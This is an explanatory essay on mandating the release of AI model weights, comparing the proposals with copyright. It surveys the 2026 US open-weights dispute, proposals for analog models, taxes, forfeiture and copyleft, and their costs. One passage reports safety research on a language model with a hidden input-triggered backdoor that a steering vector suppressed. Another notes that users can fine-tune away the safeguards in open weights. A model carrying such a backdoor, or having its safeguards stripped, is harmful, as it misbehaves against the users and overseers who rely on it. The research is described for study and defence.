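# Whether governments could require AI developers to publish model weights, and whether copyright is a good model for such a rule

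## Open weights, and the difference between allowing, banning and requiring their release

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download and run. Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all published such models. Other developers keep their models closed, holding the weights on their own servers and selling access as a service. In the United States, developers have so far been free to choose between the two. Officials and researchers have debated for several years whether to forbid developers to publish the weights of the most capable models. A government could instead require developers to publish weights, either at launch or after a period of exclusive use. Such a requirement, called a release mandate, has received much less attention. A delayed mandate would resemble copyright, which gives an author exclusive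 rights for a fixed term, after which anyone can use the work freely.

### What weights are

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of a text. It turns the text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them together with other numbers, called weights, over many layers. The weights start out random. During training, a program compares the model's predictions with real text, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats this an enormous number of times. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) likens weights to dials, which is a fair comparison, though a model can have up to a trillion of them and the training program sets them, rather than a person.

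When training ends, the developer saves the weights as files. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying the model therefore costs almost nothing, however much it cost to train. Running it normally requires holding the whole terabyte in fast memory, which takes at least thirteen specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each. Any company or university that can rent the servers can run a published model of that size, but most people can't run one at home.

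### What a download makes possible

The user of a closed service sends a request to the developer's machines, which compute an answer and send it back. The user never gets a copy of the model. The developer can log the exchange, refuse the request, close the account, or replace the model with a newer one.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways in which open models differ from closed ones: broader access, greater customisation, the ability to run locally, no way to withdraw the model and no way to monitor its use. A hospital can run an open model locally on patient records without sending them to another company. Customisation covers fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, and techniques for shrinking a model so that it runs on cheaper machines. A researcher who holds the weights can study the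 model's internal workings and repeat an experiment years later, whereas developers regularly retire closed models.

The same freedom lets a user remove the safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, but that training is stored in the weights, so further training can undo it. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that customers can do something similar when a closed developer sells fine-tuning as a service. However, the developer sets the terms and can cut the customer off.

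Open-weight and open-source releases are different, although journalists and politicians often use the terms interchangeably. In a draft statute, the policy analyst Dean W. Ball defines an open-weights release as one in which the developer makes the weights available for download, and an open-source release as one that adds the associated code and the training data, all under a recognised open-source licence. Researchers need the training data to find out how a bias in the data turns into a bias in the model, or to check whether a model scored well on a test because it had seen the questions in training. An open-weight licence may also restrict what users do with the model, but such restrictions are hard to enforce once the files are in circulation. In March 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model soon after Meta had offered them to approved researchers only.

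### Four stances

A government can ban the publication of weights, allow it, reward it or require it.

| Stance | Who decides | What the developer loses | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | The government | The option to publish, with the users and goodwill that publishing would bring | Yes: the government lifts the ban and the developer publishes late |
| Allow | The developer | Nothing by law | Only until the developer publishes |
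| Reward | The developer, at a price the government sets | Nothing if it declines; its exclusive hold on the model if it accepts | The government can end the reward, but models already published stay public |
| Require | The government | Its exclusive hold on every model the rule covers, and the secrecy of the weights | Repeal spares future models only |

The line between rewarding release and requiring it is the least firm of these, and it depends on whether a developer can refuse and stay in business. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a Manhattan Institute issue brief of October 2026, proposes a clear reward. The leading American laboratories want Congress to shield them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft of their models. Under the brief's proposal, a laboratory that claims the shield would commit to releasing capable open-weight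 versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations. A laboratory could decline the offer and carry on as before. If the reward were instead a licence to sell to the public, or an exemption from a ruinous tax, no developer could decline and stay in business, so the offer would in effect be a mandate.

A mandate need not cover the frontier model itself. *Position* (2025), which argues for mandatory release, would apply the rule only to small "analog" models that a laboratory would derive from its frontier model and publish instead.

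Older American policy work left out the fourth stance, compulsory publication. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, reviewed the options in a report on open weights. The report's page on policy approaches, *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, covers restriction, continuous monitoring, and accepting or promoting openness, with subsidies and procurement rules as possible instruments. It also includes a government-mandated "staged release", in which more and more people gain access while the developer studies the effects. This would slow the release of models that developers want to publish, but developers could still keep their models closed.

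### Why publication cannot be undone

A developer that regrets releasing a model's weights can take down its own copy and ask the websites that host the files to do the same. It cannot remove the copies on other people's machines, and their owners can keep sharing them directly with each other. People who disagree about most other questions on open models agree that release of weights, as Kapoor and colleagues write, "is irreversible".

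A developer can withdraw a closed model from use. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, withdraw its two most advanced systems, which returned to service on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). Anthropic could not have withdrawn them if their weights had been public.

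The four stances are not equally easy to reverse. A government that bans or merely allows publication can still require it next year, but one that has required it cannot undo the release of models already out. This is a reason for caution about mandates, but a weaker one than it may seem, because waiting also forfeits benefits. Suppose a model would provide one unit of public benefit a month if open, for 36 months, after which it is obsolete. There is a 2% chance that it is dangerous, and six months of testing would show whether it is. Waiting forfeits six units for certain, plus a 2% chance of forfeiting the remaining thirty, or 6.6 units in expectation. In return, it removes a 2% chance of the harm. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the harm would exceed 330 units, about nine times the model's total possible benefit.

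That condition is easy to meet for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, but probably not for one that might help someone write more convincing spam. If nobody would learn anything from the testing, delaying release has no benefit, however large the possible harm. The irreversibility of release strengthens the case for waiting when the possible harm is very large and somebody will learn something in the meantime. But a ban that outlasts a model's useful life is permanent for that model, even though the government can lift it at any time.

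### A mandate and a ban in one law

A law could require developers to release some models and ban them from releasing others. For example, it could oblige them to publish every model below some measured level of danger and forbid them to publish any model above it. A single threshold like this would leave developers no discretion over the models the law covers. If the law set a lower threshold for required release and a higher one for the ban, developers would still decide whether to release the models in between, as they do now.

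If testers wrongly judged a dangerous model safe, the state would compel a release that nobody could reverse, whereas wrongly judging a harmless model dangerous would only delay its release, since the developer or the public could ask for another test. Lawmakers who saw this would set a low limit on how dangerous a model could be before it was exempt from compulsory release. The lower they set the limit, the older and weaker the models the public would get. Testers would also have to judge each model as a hostile user might alter it, since users can remove the safeguards.

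Under a plain ban, a developer that hopes to publish its model has a reason to make it look safe. The combined law would also give a developer that hopes to keep its model to itself a reason to make it look too dangerous to give away, but still safe enough to sell. A regulator that relied on developers' own tests would have to allow for bias in either direction, depending on the firm's business.

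### Two meanings of copyright

Most news about AI and copyright concerns training data. Authors, artists and publishers accuse developers of infringing their copyright by copying their works without permission to train models, and courts have to decide whether that copying was lawful.

A copyright-style rule would treat the developer like an author. The developer would have exclusive rights in its model for a fixed term, the exclusivity period, and the model would then open to everyone. Support for such a rule doesn't depend on whether training on books is lawful, since someone could think the training lawful and favour the rule, or think it theft and oppose the rule. The two questions are connected in one way, because some people feel that a developer who built a model out of the public's writing owes the public something back, and they give this as a reason to require release. This argument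 about fairness would need separate support to show that publishing weights is the right way to meet that debt, since the writers with the strongest complaint might prefer money.

### The American dispute of 2026

In the second half of 2026, American politicians and companies argued at length about restricting open weights. The debate was triggered by Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI that performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distillation, or training its model on another model's outputs.

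On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models must meet the same standards as American ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* describes this demand as awkward, because detailed safety standards for American models did not yet exist. Bessent also spoke of sanctions. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. According to SiliconANGLE, this would in effect have barred American companies from using the laboratories' models without a licence. These measures were aimed at Americans who might download the models, because Washington cannot easily stop a company in Beijing from publishing them.

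The industry replied on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatory companies, including Nvidia and Amazon. Meta and IBM also signed, and Google and OpenAI added their names over the following weekend. The signatories conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" but argued against prohibition, because defenders against cyberattacks need capable models as much as attackers do. They asked the government for more computing power for startups and researchers, shared datasets and evaluation tools, and restraint about "premature restrictions", but not for a rule requiring anyone to publish weights.

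Opposing a ban on open weights also doesn't commit the signatories to supporting a requirement to release them, because a permitted act can be either optional or compulsory. Google and OpenAI, which keep their leading models closed, could sign without contradiction because they want release to be optional. The signatories' arguments do give some support to a requirement, though they didn't ask for one. If open weights lower prices and free customers from dependence on one supplier, then releasing more weights, including those of the signatories' own best models, would presumably do more of both. But an argument for a requirement would also have to show that developers would go on training expensive models they couldn't keep to themselves and that the models would be safe to publish, and the signatories claimed neither.

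Anthropic, which did not sign, published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 27 July. Amodei wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called such models a public good so long as they lack dangerous capabilities. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would miss the people worth worrying about, who are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

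Critics doubted the denial. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, wrote that the company wanted to ban everything that makes open models good. Whether testing would amount to a ban depends on the standard for passing. If a model fails whenever a user could remove its safeguards, no highly capable open model will pass. If testers instead judge a model by how much harm it would add without its safeguards, some will pass. Amodei left that to the tests. Either way, a developer whose model passed could still keep it closed, so this position, too, is about banning release and doesn't support requiring it.

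The White House appears to have stepped back from restriction. Later that summer it settled a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber capabilities of new models before release, but declined to publish the text. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that, according to insiders, the framework covers only closed "state-of-the-art" models. Tech Brew guesses that officials want more American open models to compete with the Chinese ones, which fits a remark by the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, that the administration is "extremely interested" in ways to build American open source. The exemption from review is at most a mild reward for publishing weights, and developers still decide whether to publish them.

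Congress has concentrated on safety duties. In July Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to publish a safety framework covering, among other things, how they keep their weights secure (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that in September Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. In October *Politico* published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to stop the release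 of a dangerous model.

The newest text is the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, who released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December (the draft was noted by Targeted News Service). In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promise safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Like the Senate proposal, the act would let the government hold a model back. No sponsor of these bills has described a power to require a model's release, and as of early December 2026 no legislature appears to have enacted a general duty to publish weights.

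## What has been proposed: duties, conditions, taxes and penalties

Most people who want to make developers publish weights are not legislators, and most of their proposals are short. The most detailed is the analog-model rule already mentioned, from four researchers at the AI company Martian. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) would require every laboratory that releases a frontier model to publish a much smaller relative of it. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued in a December 2025 essay, *Balance of power*, that governments should "mandate more diffusion" of technology, and suggested a tax that falls to zero for companies that share their technology. The privacy campaigner Alexander Hanff proposed in *The Register*, a technology news site, that unlawfully trained models should pass into the public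 domain. An online petition with fifteen signatures, *Join the Movement to Open Sourcing Older AI Models*, asks companies to open their old models instead of retiring them.

Governments already ask for openness in return for money or permission. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum from the White House budget office, Vought (2025) told American agencies to share the models they commission. For *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union*, Drabczyk and Tarkowski (2026) interviewed teams whose public grants require them to publish. Some of those teams want copyright law to favour developers who publish. People whose work is used for training could also set the condition themselves. In *The case for contextual copyleft*, Shanklin, Hine and colleagues (2026) designed a licence for open-source code that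 would also apply to any model trained on that code.

| Proposal | What becomes public | Trigger | Delay | Licence | What the developer gets | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analog models (Upadhyay and colleagues) | A model 0.5–5% the size of the frontier model, with training scripts or equivalent documentation | Release of a frontier model | 1–3 months | Apache 2.0, MIT or similar | Nothing | Fines, suspension of later releases, public notices |
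| Tax on closed technology (Buterin) | The technology behind a product | Selling a proprietary product | The developer chooses | Open source would qualify | No tax | The tax |
| Forfeiture (Hanff) | The whole model | Unlawful training | None | Public domain | Nothing | The release itself |
| Release on retirement (petition) | The old model | Withdrawal from service | The model's commercial life | Open source, perhaps with limits on use | Perhaps a tax break | None |
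| Procurement (Vought) | Custom-built models and weights | Use by a federal agency | None stated | Open source, where practicable | The contract price | None on the developer |
| European public funding | At least the weights | Accepting the grant | None stated | Open, commercial use allowed | The grant | Left to the grant agreement |
| Wider research exception (European developers) | Weights and code | Training under the exception | None stated | Open | Freedom to train without permission | Copyright liability |
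| Contextual copyleft (Shanklin and colleagues) | The model, with information about its architecture and data | Training on code under the licence | None stated | Copyleft | Use of the code | A copyright claim |

Only the procurement rules and funding conditions are in operation; the rest are ideas. Only Upadhyay and colleagues and Hanff would require release from a developer that had not first accepted some benefit, and Hanff would do so only if the developer had broken the law. The analog-model proposal is therefore the closest to a worked-out general mandate, and it deliberately leaves frontier models closed.

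### A small model for every large one

Under this proposal, a laboratory with a trillion-parameter model would have to publish a smaller one with 5 to 50 billion parameters. The small model would have the same or a closely related architecture and the same training data and objectives, and the laboratory would finish it by distillation from the large one. The laboratory would publish it one to three months after the large model went on sale, following a security evaluation. The release would include the weights, a general description of the data, and either the training scripts or equivalent documentation.

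The size range is deliberately wide so that the laboratory can keep the original model's exact size secret. Someone who downloaded an 8-billion-parameter analog could infer only that the original had between 160 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that releases be voluntary or subsidised for the first year and mandatory after that. They point to American export-control law and the EU's AI Act for enforcement, though it is doubtful that either could be used to impose such a duty.

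The proposed licensing terms call for a permissive open-source licence but would let a laboratory forbid military or surveillance use. As *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes, the Open Source Initiative's definition rules out discrimination between fields of use, so an approved licence such as MIT or Apache can't contain that restriction. A legislator would have to choose between requiring an approved licence and allowing the restriction.

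The reason for publishing a small model is that outsiders could do safety research on it and the results would carry over to the large one. The evidence that they would carry over comes mainly from experiments with steering vectors. While a language model runs, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which a researcher adds to the activations to change the model's behaviour, for instance to make it more likely to refuse harmful requests.

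Narmeen Oozeer, one of the Martian authors, led an experiment on a model with a hidden backdoor, which made it misbehave whenever a certain trigger appeared in its input. The team found a vector that suppressed the backdoor in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. They then trained a small neural network to translate that model's activations into those of a larger one, and used it to transfer the vector to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen and a 3-billion-parameter Llama. The trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to under 5% in both, within two percentage points of the rate with a vector made directly for the larger model. Across seven behaviours, transferred vectors usually performed within 5 to 10% of vectors made for the target model.

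Lee and colleagues used a simpler translation, a linear map fitted on 100,000 random tokens (fragments of text). They moved seven steering directions from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters into one with 8 billion. The directions worked as well as the larger model's own at every strength tested. An anti-toxicity vector from GPT-2 Large also cut toxicity in GPT-2 XL by 20 to 25%, the same as in GPT-2 Large. Lee's and Upadhyay's teams each spent less than $80 on computing.

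These results are good, but the experiments were much smaller in scale than the mandate would require. The largest jump in size was eightfold, from 1 billion parameters to 8 billion. An analog under the mandate would be 20 to 200 times smaller than its frontier model, which would itself be far larger than any model in the experiments. Lee and colleagues did find that models from 1 to 70 billion parameters arrange their vocabularies in very similar ways, which makes transfer across larger gaps more plausible. But a fix for deception that worked in the small model could still fail in the large one. Upadhyay and colleagues accept that some behaviours may appear only at frontier scale and that the research is young.

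They also cite an OpenAI experiment by Burns and colleagues, in which a model of GPT-2's class supervised the training of GPT-4, and say that this recovered over 90% of GPT-4's performance on standard benchmarks. The original abstract reports only that, with the best method, the supervised GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. The experiment also tested whether a strong model can learn from a weak teacher's labels, not whether a safety fix can be moved between models.

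Even where transfer works, only the laboratory can do it, because both translation methods need the internal numbers of the larger model, which stay secret under this proposal. An outside researcher could publish a vector that removes a fault from the analog, but only the laboratory could test whether it removes the same fault from the product, and the laboratory would not have to install it. The mandate would need a second duty, to test outside findings and report the results, which Upadhyay and colleagues don't include.

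It is also unclear how general the transfer is. Oozeer's team moved a vector from Qwen to Llama, two families from different companies. If fixes transfer that easily between unrelated models, researchers can use the open models they already have. The case for compelling a laboratory to publish an analog is strongest if transfer works well from a closely related model and badly from an unrelated one. A laboratory could settle this at little cost by comparing an analog with an ordinary open model of the same size.

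### What an analog model would cost

Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost $92,759, or about 0.1% of a frontier model's training budget. Most of that, $70,053, pays for 5,700 hours on a GPU (the specialised chip used for training) at $12.29 an hour. Distillation adds $12,290, safety training $8,603, and three years of hosting $1,813.

The training figure can be checked, because training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The hourly price matches Amazon's rate at the time for Nvidia's H100 chip. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second at the precision normally used for training, and a well-run job achieves some 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. The budget therefore buys

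5,700 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 8.2 × 10²¹ operations,

which is enough for

8.2 × 10²¹ ÷ (6 × 8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹¹ tokens,

or about 170 billion. That is a sensible amount if the aim is to get the most out of a small computing budget, for which the usual rule is 20 tokens per parameter. It is nowhere near what a frontier model reads, and the proposal requires identical training data.

DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, was trained on roughly 22 tokens per parameter, or almost 15 trillion tokens, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026). An 8-billion-parameter version would be 1.2% of its size, well within the permitted range. Training it on the same text would take about 490,000 GPU-hours and cost about $6 million, some 87 times the budgeted figure. The actual cost may be even higher. Meta reported using 1.3 million GPU-hours to train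 its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on a similar amount of text, which would cost $16 million at the same hourly rate.

Upadhyay and colleagues say that cost should rise in proportion to size when the data stay the same, but they expect the analog to save money by sharing the frontier model's infrastructure. Sharing would save the expense of collecting and cleaning data, but it wouldn't reduce the computation, which is what the $70,053 pays for. A model 0.5 to 5% as large as another, with the same kind of architecture and trained on the same text, costs roughly 0.5 to 5% as much to train.

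A legislator could keep the cost low by dropping the requirement of identical data and letting laboratories train analogs on a sample, or largely on the frontier model's outputs. The analog would then be a worse guide to faults that come from particular training data. The legislator could instead keep the requirement and accept the higher cost. A company that spends a billion dollars on a model can still afford $6 million, so the proposal is workable despite the mistake. The mistake matters more if the threshold for a "frontier" model is low enough to include small developers.

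Lost sales could cost a developer more than chips. Upadhyay and colleagues respond by pointing to Meta's LLaMA models, which researchers used in more than sixty peer-reviewed safety studies. They write that the models did not measurably reduce Meta's revenue from selling access to its models. But Meta earns its money from advertising and had no large business in selling access for an open model to damage. LLaMA was also not a smaller version of a closed product. A laboratory that depends on subscriptions could lose more, particularly if it also sells small, cheap models, because a free analog of 50 billion parameters would compete with those directly.

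### A tax on keeping technology closed

Buterin arrived at his tax proposal through software licensing. He had long preferred permissive licences, which let anyone reuse code for any purpose, but in 2025 he switched to copyleft, which requires people who build on a work to share the result on the same terms. According to The Block's *Ethereum co-creator Vitalik Buterin advocates for 'copyleft' software publishing*, he thought the industry had become too mercenary for appeals to niceness, and wanted to back open source with "hard power" by having developers share some of their code only with people who shared their own. Unlike copyleft, a tax also puts pressure on companies that can do without the code.

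Buterin models his tax on the EU's carbon border levy, which charges importers for the emissions from producing their goods. His tax would charge products, foreign or domestic, according to how proprietary they are, and a company that shared its technology would owe nothing. He sketches the idea without setting rates and applies it to technology in general, which would include AI models.

Suppose the tax on a fully closed model is 10% of sales. A developer with sales of $2 billion a year pays $200 million a year to keep its weights secret, and will publish them once publishing would cost it less than that. Just after launch, when no rival has anything as good, publishing might cost it most of its profit, so it pays the tax. Two years later, several open models do the same work and secrecy is worth little, so it publishes. The tax would produce something like an exclusivity period without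 an official having to set its length.

The drawback of such a tax is that developers would keep the models with the most valuable secrets closed longest, and advocates most want those models released. The government could raise the rate, but a ruinous tax is in effect a mandate, and this one would lack the safety exemptions that a mandate would presumably contain. Tax inspectors have no reason to check whether a model is dangerous, so the tax would need an exemption for developers who are forbidden to publish.

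The tax would also need a scale of secrecy, because somebody would have to decide, for example, what discount a developer earns by publishing weights but withholding training data. A self-assessed tax, which economists call a Harberger tax, would avoid the need for a scale. The developer would declare what its exclusive hold on a model is worth, pay a percentage of that sum each year, and have to sell at the declared price to a government that wished to publish the weights. A low declaration would reduce the tax but risk a forced sale at a low price. This version would also compensate the developer at a price it had chosen.

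### Forfeiture as a punishment

Hanff's proposal to move a model into the public domain is a penalty for breaking the law. American regulators have already used a harsher one. In a 2021 settlement, the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete the facial-recognition models it had built from its users' pictures. Hanff's penalty would also take away the developer's profit, but unlike deletion, it would preserve whatever was useful in the model.

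Public-domain status would not be enough, though, because it only removes the need for permission to copy a work. A company could comply while keeping the only copy on its own servers, so a court would also have to order publication.

A harder problem is deciding which models a forfeiture rule would cover. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the American rulings so far. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in June 2025, Judge Alsup held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, an exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He held that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not fair use. Anthropic settled the piracy claim for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. On this reasoning, Anthropic's wrong was building a pirated library, and it's unclear that its models were unlawful. A forfeiture rule would have to specify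 whether one pirated book is enough for a model to be forfeited, whether it takes a million, or whether only the act of training matters.

Forfeiture would also affect developers unevenly. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued over the training of Llama, whose weights Meta had already given away. If they had won, forfeiture would have barely affected Meta, but a closed developer that had done the same thing could have lost its main product.

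Forfeiture does little for the people who were wronged. An author whose books were used to train a model without permission gets no money, and anyone can then use the model to write competing books. Publication could make matters worse for victims of personal data misuse, which was Everalbum's offence and is closer to Hanff's own field. Models memorise some of their training data, so a court that ordered the publication of weights containing medical records would be releasing those records to the whole world, with no way to recall them. Forfeiture makes most sense where the harm was to the public or where the victims have already received damages.

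### Release on retirement

Developers regularly withdraw old models, which often annoys customers who have built products around them. The petition proposes that companies publish these models, perhaps under licences with some limits on use, and that governments might encourage them with tax breaks. Its fifteen signatures are no evidence of public demand, but the proposal has some appeal because a developer that has stopped selling a model seems to lose little by giving it away. Elon Musk's company xAI did roughly this voluntarily in August 2025, when it published Grok 2.5, which a newer model had replaced.

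A developer would still lose something by publishing a retired model's weights, since the old model can draw customers from the new one and its weights reveal something about how the developer builds its successors. A worse problem with retirement as a legal trigger is that the developer decides when it happens. A company that wanted to avoid publishing could keep an old model nominally on sale forever, at a price nobody would pay. A rule could prevent this by requiring publication on withdrawal or two years after launch, whichever comes first. That would be a copyright-style rule whose term ends early if the model is withdrawn. Depositing the weights with a trustee at launch, similar to the escrow Richard Stallman once proposed for source code, would stop the developer from losing the files in the meantime.

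### Openness as a condition of public money

A government can ask for the weights of a model it pays for. Vought's memorandum of April 2025 requires American agencies to share their custom-developed code, expressly including models and model weights, with the rest of the federal government and, where practicable, to release it to the public as open source. This applies to models an agency bought as well as those it built.

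The memorandum's term "custom-developed" excludes the standard commercial models that most agencies use, such as a chatbot available to any customer. The memorandum also makes exceptions for intellectual property and export-control law, for risks to national security, privacy or public safety, for risks to the agency's own work, and for contracts that forbid release. A supplier can use the last exception by asking for such a clause and offering a lower price in exchange. Still, the memorandum establishes that the government can own, share and publish weights like any other software it has paid for.

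European funders go further. Drabczyk and Tarkowski held eight interviews with people from seven projects. The interviewees agreed that publicly funded model builders must at least publish the weights and allow commercial use, but nobody was sure what else "open source" required. The team behind GAMS, a Slovenian family of models, said its duty came from a national law on scientific research. The OpenEuroLLM consortium, which is building models for the official European languages, said commercial usability was a precondition of its EU grant.

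The larger awards come as computing time. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) named a group led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages. The call had asked for a model with at least 400 billion parameters. According to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, the prize was up to 2.5% of the capacity of Europe's shared supercomputers for a year, in exchange for commitments that included open science. CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* describes an earlier, less demanding EU competition, whose winners could either release their models for non-commercial use or publish their research findings, so a team could receive computing time without releasing its weights.

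South Korea offered a combined 200 billion won (about $145 million) in support to five consortia led by companies such as Naver Cloud and LG AI Research. The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025) reports that the winners had proposed open-source policies allowing commercial use. The science ministry later said it would release the models in stages, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Presents Work Plan to Presidential Office*.

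Funding can buy more openness than any mandate proposed so far would require. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss model whose developers released its weights and its training and evaluation code under the Apache licence, and identified every dataset they used, all of them public. Upadhyay and colleagues would ask commercial laboratories only for a general description of their data.

But one funded project in the interviews, the Dutch GPT-NL, refused to open its model. It publishes its code and data but licenses the model, free for research and for a fee to businesses, because it needs the income to pay for later versions. Its team also assumed that Dutch competition law would bar it from offering a publicly funded model for free, since that would undercut private sellers. Even if the team misread the law, a grant that pays for one model but bars its builders from charging for it would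 leave them without funding for the next.

Funding conditions also affect only developers that need the funding. Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single round in February 2026, according to Grogan. That is about two hundred times what Korea divided among five consortia. No plausible grant would persuade such a company to give away its best model. A benefit that only the state can supply might persuade it, which is why the Manhattan Institute's brief proposes protection from antitrust law and some Europeans have considered copyright.

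### Permission to train, in exchange for release

EU copyright law has two exceptions that let people copy protected works to analyse them by computer, which is generally taken to include training a model. Article 3 of the 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations and heritage institutions do this for scientific research, using anything they can lawfully access. Article 4 lets anyone do it, including companies, but they must delete the copies once the analysis is finished, and copyright owners can opt out.

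Almost all the research teams that Drabczyk and Tarkowski interviewed could have relied on Article 3. All but one of those that trained on protected text nevertheless followed Article 4, partly to protect their reputations and partly because they planned to publish models that businesses could use, which they feared would make their research legally commercial. Public funders' insistence on open release for commercial use thus has the perverse effect of pushing teams towards the stricter exception, and the teams then spend their small budgets checking opt-outs that have no standard form. One interviewee said that filtering out opt-outs written in ordinary text would use a significant part of the project's computing budget.

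Several interviewees would rather define research by how its product is released. Any publicly funded developer would get the benefits of Article 3 if it distributed its weights and code under open licences. Drabczyk and Tarkowski recommend a narrower change, a statement in law that research and heritage institutions don't lose those benefits by publishing openly. Paul Keller, a copyright policy specialist quoted in Techdirt's *Public AI, Built On Open Source, Is The Way Forward*, believes that this is already the law, as long as the institution doesn't itself commercialise the model.

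The interviewees' version would be a true exchange of permission for openness, but only for work funded by public grants. Extending it to every developer would be a much bigger step, because a commercial laboratory could then train on works whose owners had opted out, provided it made the resulting model freely available. The public would benefit, but the owners would lose both the right to refuse and the fee they might have charged for permission. The exchange might also attract only developers who already planned to publish their models, without changing what the others do.

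In the United States, Congress currently has little to offer developers in exchange for releasing their weights. If training is fair use, developers can already do what the exception would allow. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes that question as still partly open: the judge in *Kadrey* ruled for Meta on the record before him, but wrote at length that authors might well win if they proved that machine-written substitutes were flooding their market. If a higher court agreed, American developers would need permission on an enormous scale, and Congress could grant it on the condition that they release their weights.

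### Copyleft claims on models

Authors can try to impose the same bargain without legislation. Copyleft licences such as the GPL, which covers the Linux kernel, let anyone use a program on condition that modified versions they distribute come with source code on the same terms. Wikipedia's text carries a similar "share-alike" condition. Developers have trained models on large amounts of copyleft code and Wikipedia text. The consultancy inno3 cites a study by Katzy and colleagues, which found strong copyleft notices in about 16 million of the 171 million comments it examined at the top of code files in training datasets. If a model counts as a modified version of its training data, its developer might be obliged to publish it.

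*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a legal study of generative AI and copyright, concludes that a model is most likely a derivative work of its training data. inno3 notes that no court has ruled on this for copyleft material. Open Future's *The Impact of Share Alike/CopyLeft Licensing on Generative AI* explains a more basic weakness of the usual licences in its summary of a study by Kacper Szkalej and Martin Senftleben of the University of Amsterdam. A licence's conditions bind only people who need its permission, so a developer can ignore them where an exception or fair use already allows the training.

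Szkalej and Senftleben suggest that authors could reserve their rights, where the law lets them, and then license training on the condition that the developer shares the trained model on the same terms. Article 4's opt-out makes this possible in Europe, at least against commercial developers.

The Contextual Copyleft AI licence, from Yale's Digital Ethics Center, is a licence of this kind for source code. Shanklin and colleagues would treat a model trained on the code as a derivative work, and Digital Watch's *Yale proposal targets transparency gap in AI development* describes the resulting duty as making key information about the architecture and training data freely available. They consider the licence feasible under present American law provided that training on open-source code isn't fair use, a point developers contest. They also accept that open models carry a greater risk of misuse,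 and want separate regulation to deal with it. A licence can't deal with that risk because it takes effect whenever someone trains on the code, whatever the model can do.

Practical obstacles would remain even if the courts sided with the authors. Copyleft licences usually require a derivative work to carry the same licence. It follows from the reading in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* that a model trained on works under two incompatible licences could satisfy neither. Its developer couldn't comply by publishing it, and would have to remove some of the data and train again.

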